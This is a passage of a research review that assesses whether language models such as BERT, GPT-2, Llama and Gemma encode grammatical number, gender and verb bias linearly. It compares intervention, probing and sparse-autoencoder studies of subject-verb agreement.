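Hao and Linzen give two main examples of earlier interventions in which, as they see it, a linear encoding only influenced the model's choices. Both come from papers Linzen co-wrote. But neither experiment reversed a linear encoding of subject number.

The first example is AlterRep's original experiment, in which Ravfogel and colleagues gave BERT sentences like "The skater that the officers love ____ happy" and changed whether the vector at the masked verb encoded a position inside or outside the relative clause. If BERT treats the verb as inside the clause, it should choose "are" to agree with "officers". The intervention was therefore meant to change which noun the verb agrees with, without changing either noun's number. The researchers put every verb in their training sentences in the past tense so that the directions would not capture number agreement.

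Hao and Linzen measured the probability of the wrong verb as a share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". For BERT-base, this share started at 8% and rose by at most 14 percentage points, when they intervened at layer 7. The opposite change, which correctly marked the verb as outside the clause, could help little because BERT was already right 95% of the time. Among only the sentences that BERT had got wrong, this change corrected up to 30% of its choices. They reported that no effect in the experiment exceeded 35 points.

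These effects are small compared with Hao and Linzen's 84.6% error rate, but they come from changing how BERT encodes clause boundaries rather than subject number. BERT might mark clause boundaries in several ways, or find the subject without relying much on them. Ravfogel and colleagues also changed only the vector at the masked verb, while Hao and Linzen's main result comes from changing the vectors at every position. Both experiments used the same intervention strength, so that does not explain the difference.

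The second example, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021), did study subject number, but by changing individual neurons. The researchers took a sentence with a singular subject, recorded the value one neuron would have if the subject were plural, and gave the neuron that value while the model processed the original sentence. They did this for neurons in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet, language models that predict words differently from BERT.

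Changing one neuron at a time can produce small effects even when a model encodes number entirely linearly, because a linear encoding can be spread over hundreds of coordinates. If 768 coordinates contributed equally to a weighted sum, changing one of them would change the sum by less than 0.2% of the difference between singular and plural. Finlayson and colleagues suggest changing groups of neurons together as a next step.

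Their measurements also aren't directly comparable to a change in accuracy. They divided the probability of the wrong verb by the correct verb's, and calculated how much this ratio grew relative to its original value. When they switched the subject between singular and plural, the ratio in simple sentences grew by between 1,000 and 5,000 times its original value, depending on the size of GPT-2. Changing a single neuron can increase the ratio considerably without making the wrong verb more likely than the correct one.

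Canby and colleagues provide a better comparison because they applied AlterRep to subject number in BERT. Before the intervention, BERT was 98.62% accurate on natural sentences from Wikipedia. Reversing number at the masked verb in the final layer made nearly all of its choices wrong at most settings of α. Ravfogel and colleagues had used the same method at the same position, but found the expected effects of clause boundaries only in the middle layers. Their weak result in 2021 therefore probably reflects how BERT uses clause boundaries more than any weakness of AlterRep.

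## Does the result support the linear representation hypothesis?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions or linear subspaces of their hidden vectors. Hao and Linzen's result supports the modest claim that models represent some concepts this way. An experiment on a single concept could not support the stronger claim that they represent all concepts this way.

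Hao and Linzen wrote about "linear encodings" and did not use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", which few people used at the time. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 16 papers containing the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025.

### Which version does the BERT result bear on?

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all features, from a weak version, which covers only some. A single clear counterexample refutes the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute, because showing that one feature is not linearly represented leaves open whether others are. They therefore argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the test data. Hao and Linzen's main result can meet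 that standard. In layer 8 of BERT-base, for sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, eight directions carry enough information about subject number to reverse most choices between "is" and "are".

Park, Choe and Veitch introduced a different division, which Lee and colleagues restate. It separates three things that "linear" might mean.

| Version | What it claims about number | How Hao and Linzen's experiment bears on it |
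|---|---|---|
| Subspace | The differences between paired vectors, such as those for "author" and "authors", all lie in one shared subspace | No direct test, because the method does not compare such pairs |
| Measurement | A linear probe can read number from a vector | The method assumes it, because the directions come from linear probes |
| Intervention | Adding a steering vector, the same for every input, changes the number | A close relative of this claim, and the main thing they tested |

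Hao and Linzen's intervention is similar to adding a fixed steering vector, but the amount they subtract depends on each vector's own coordinates. A steering vector that turns singulars into plurals would push plurals further in the plural direction, so reversing both groups would take two opposite steering vectors. Both methods move a vector only along the directions for number, so a successful reversal is still good evidence for the idea behind the intervention version of the linear representation hypothesis.

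Park, Choe and Veitch proved that the three versions are equivalent if we choose a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors. They also found a linear representation of plurality in the last layer of Llama 2. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only a model's last layer, where the model calculates its probabilities directly from weighted sums of the vector's entries. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction a probe can read in layer 8 of BERT will also change the verb. Hao and Linzen had to find that out by experiment, so their result adds something to the theory.

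### Does reversing the verb show what determines it?

Hao and Linzen infer that these directions determine the verb because reversing them reverses the verb. The large intensity of their intervention weakens this inference. Suppose BERT's later layers simply add up the evidence for a singular verb, and that the number subspace contributes 1 unit while the rest of the vector contributes 2. A strong enough reversal would still make the verb plural, even though the subspace supplied only a third of the original evidence.

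| Intensity α | Number subspace | Rest of the vector | Total | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | is |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | is |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | is |
| 5 | −4 | 2 | −2 | are |

Here the subspace supplies a third of the evidence, but the verb still reverses at α = 5. In this simple model, a reversal at α = 5 means that the rest of the vector contributes less than four times as much as the subspace. A reversal at α = 2 would mean that the subspace contributes more than the rest of the vector.

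Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, measured the two contributions separately in GPT-2-large and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They ran the models on the Wikipedia sentences from Linzen's 2016 test and took the vector from which each model predicts the next word. They found a single direction for number using LEACE, a method that calculates how to remove all the information about a concept that a linear classifier could use. They then split each vector into its component along that direction and the remainder.

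In ordinary text, the number coordinate is correlated with the rest of the vector, which makes it hard to tell where the number information is. If a model had only seen "walk" in the plural and "goes" in the singular, knowing which verb was coming would reveal the number, even without the number direction. Guerner and colleagues broke this correlation by combining the number coordinate from one context with the rest of the vector from other contexts. They call the share of number information that the coordinate still provides *encapsulation*. A value of 1 would mean that the coordinate alone provides all the number information that the full vector normally does.

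Encapsulation, the share of the information provided by the number coordinate, was 0.52 for GPT-2-large and 0.55 for Llama 2. The rest of the vector, with the number coordinate drawn from other contexts, provided 0.22 and 0.24 of the information. Separating the two parts therefore lost about a quarter of the information.

Even so, the single direction was enough to control the verb. Guerner and colleagues replaced only the number coordinate of the vector, using values from contexts that called for a singular or a plural verb. The models then preferred the verb form matching the new value almost as often as the unaltered models preferred the correct form. Guerner and colleagues conclude that a direction can control a model's output without being the true causal direction, as long as it contains a significant share of the information. If they are right, Hao and Linzen's reversal does not show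 that their eight directions are the whole of BERT's encoding.

However, an encapsulation of about 0.5 is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem, because a direction with that score could still indicate the right verb in most sentences. Even a few errors greatly reduce the information a signal carries. A signal that correctly indicates one of two equally likely options 90% of the time carries only 53% as much information as a perfect one. This is only a rough guide, since encapsulation compares the direction with the full vector and not with a perfect signal.

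Hao and Linzen's best reply is that their claim does not require the subspace to contain all the information about number. In their usage, an encoding determines the verb if the model's choice of verb matches the encoding when other information disagrees, and control demonstrates this. Guerner and colleagues' experiment supports this reply, because its replacement values came from real contexts and so were not exaggerated. Guerner and colleagues also cannot tell whether the missing information reflects a non-linear encoding or a flaw in how LEACE chose the direction. They think a better method might find one direction that contains all of it.

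This reply works if "determines" means "overrides", but not on the stronger reading, that number is encoded only in these directions. It is also less secure for layer 8 of BERT than for the vectors that Guerner and colleagues studied, which are used directly to predict the next word.

### A single axis in models of up to 32 billion parameters

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) tested subject-verb agreement in six models. He asked whether one direction is enough to choose the verb and whether the models can still choose correctly without it. He wrote 1,200 prompts, split evenly between singular and plural subjects, and used half of the prompts to find the direction and the rest to test it. Each prompt contained a second noun of the opposite number, as in "The key to the cabinets". Some were ungrammatical, such as "There key near the boxes", to make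 it harder for a model to rely on word order.

For each prompt, Schiffman calculated a plural-verb score by adding the model's raw scores for "are" and "were" and subtracting those for "is" and "was". He then looked for directions along which the hidden vectors vary from prompt to prompt and small changes affect the verb score. He put the vectors, minus their average, into a matrix H and the score's sensitivities to each coordinate into a matrix J. When he found the leading components of HJᵀ, one direction dominated in every model.

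He tested this axis by keeping only the coordinate along it and setting the rest of the vector to its average, by removing the axis, and by flipping each vector to the other side of the average. The figures below are the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher plural-verb score than a singular prompt, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal.

| Model | Parameters | Unchanged | Only the axis | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
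|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Removing the axis lowered the scores well below chance, which is odd if removal only deletes information. The probable explanation is that the second noun in the prompts always has the opposite number from the subject, so a model that loses the subject's number and uses the second noun's instead will choose the wrong verb. For the same reason, the flipped scores overstate how much of the effect comes from reversing the subject's number. But flipping lowered the score further than removal in every model, so it did more than erase that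 number. The second noun may also explain why the models did better with only the axis than with their full vectors.

Schiffman's flip is an exact reflection about the average, so it doesn't overshoot or assume that singular and plural lie on opposite sides of zero. In one example, "The key next to the cabinets", it lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When he applied the flip repeatedly as the models wrote longer texts, adjusting its strength at each step, GPT-2 Medium wrote that "all men is created equal". Errors also appeared with "has" and "have", which he had not used to find the axis, so the axis is less likely to encode only a preference among four verb forms.

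Schiffman used the models' verb scores to choose the axis, so the effect may have been built in, a problem Hao and Linzen's probes did not have. However, Schiffman's axis is very similar to the difference between the average plural and average singular vectors, with a cosine of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical direction).

These results suggest that linear encodings of number are common among language models, including models much larger than BERT. They are weaker evidence about the middle layers. Schiffman changed the vector at the last word of the prompt, from which the model predicts the verb, and the flip worked best at least seven eighths of the way through each model. The closest comparison in BERT is the masked verb's position in layers 10 to 12, not the subject's position in earlier layers.

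### Is singular the opposite of plural or its absence?

A single axis can encode number in two ways. Singular and plural may be opposite values, or plural may be a mark that singular nouns lack. Linguists call the second arrangement privative. Solinsky and Pakhomov used sparse autoencoders and found evidence for it in Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a long list. It first calculates a strength for every feature. The type that Solinsky and Pakhomov trained on Pythia's layers keeps only the strongest few and sets the others to zero. The autoencoder then multiplies each remaining feature by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors. Because the autoencoder can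 use only a few features at a time, many of them come to match something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns for people.

To measure a feature's effect, Solinsky and Pakhomov used pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". They set the feature's strength in the plural sentence to its strength in the singular one, and measured how far the model's verb preference moved towards that of the singular sentence, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. They then did the reverse. Their measure of preference combined 367 pairs of verb forms, so it did not depend on "is" and "are" alone.

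The table gives the results for the feature with the largest effect in each model's embedding layer. The sentences have either a relative clause after the subject, as above, or a prepositional phrase, as in "The man in the park".

| Model | Relative clause: plural to singular | Relative clause: singular to plural | Prepositional phrase: plural to singular | Prepositional phrase: singular to plural |
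|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

All of these features are stronger on plural nouns. Across the three models, Solinsky and Pakhomov found only one embedding feature that was stronger on singular nouns, and it was in Llama. In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural mark from a plural noun also had a larger effect than adding it to a singular noun, but in Llama adding the mark worked better. They also found that Pythia favours singular verbs by default, and that plural nouns work mainly by suppressing this default.

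Hao and Linzen's formula assumes a symmetry between singular and plural that a privative encoding, which marks only plural nouns, could break. If singular nouns have a coordinate of 0 along the plural direction, the formula removes the plural mark from plural subjects but cannot add one to singular subjects, so the model would always choose "is".

BERT did not behave like this at layer 8, where the reversal worked in both directions. Its accuracy was 15.4%, so if half the subjects were singular, BERT must have chosen "are" for at least 69% of the singular ones, even if it got every plural one wrong.

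This does not mean that BERT differs from the other three models. A sparse autoencoder adds a constant to its calculations, so a feature strength of zero need not mean a coordinate of zero in the model's own vectors. Singular nouns could therefore lack the plural feature and still lie on the opposite side of zero from plural nouns. The autoencoder's design also favours features with no negative values, which makes a one-sided description of grammatical number more likely. The difference in effect sizes is stronger evidence of asymmetry than the lack of singular features, but it holds in only two of the three models.

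Solinsky and Pakhomov also suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several. In Pythia, different plural features responded most strongly to people, to objects, and to words connected with art or religion. The larger models had fewer features for grammatical number, with one dominant feature in each, which fits better with Schiffman's single axis.

### Which other features behave like number?

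Hao and Linzen left open which other features a model's hidden vectors encode linearly. Grammatical gender seems a natural candidate, because French adjectives agree with nouns in gender much as English verbs agree with subjects in number. Guerner and colleagues tried to control the choice between forms such as "français" and "française" in a French version of GPT-2 but failed, with an encapsulation of only 0.34. They attribute this to the model, which was smaller than GPT-2-large and was trained on less text, and they report that small English models also did notably worse on number. The failure is therefore weak evidence against a linear encoding of gender.

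A direction can also encode a property that varies by degree, unlike number and gender, which have only a few possible values. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied verb bias, a verb's preference for one of two sentence structures, such as "I gave her a book" and "I gave a book to her". They took hidden vectors from Llama-2-13B at the verb, after the model had read several sentences with the same verb and structure, and averaged them into steering vectors. Adding one of these to the vector at the verb in a new sentence made the model more likely to use the structure from the earlier sentences, as long as the steering vector came from layer 15 or later. The verb's bias also affected the result.

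Zhou and colleagues then used regression to find a direction that predicts verb bias, on a scale from 0 to 1, and moved each steering vector along it. When they changed every bias b to 1 − b, the relationship between a verb's real bias and its effect on the model reversed. When they gave all verbs the same extreme bias, the differences between verbs nearly disappeared. This is a finer test than reversing "is" and "are", because the size of the change had to match as well as its direction. However, the test used only 22 verbs, and the researchers edited averaged vectors that they added to the model rather than the model's own vectors.

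Lee and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle rather than along a single direction. A circle keeps each day next to its neighbours, whereas a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. This counts against the strong version of the hypothesis if "linear" means one direction per feature. But a circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace, so the evidence is compatible with a looser version that only requires a small subspace.

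Even when a model's vectors form a curve, the model may not use the curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which of two two-digit numbers was larger. The vectors for the numbers lay on a curve, but changing the coordinate along a single direction was enough to affect the answer. For example, when the model compares 3 and 10, a successful intervention that replaces its information about the 3 with information about 60 makes it answer "3", because it now treats the first number as larger. Hindupur and colleagues limit this conclusion to comparison, and note that a model may use the curve for other tasks, such as addition.
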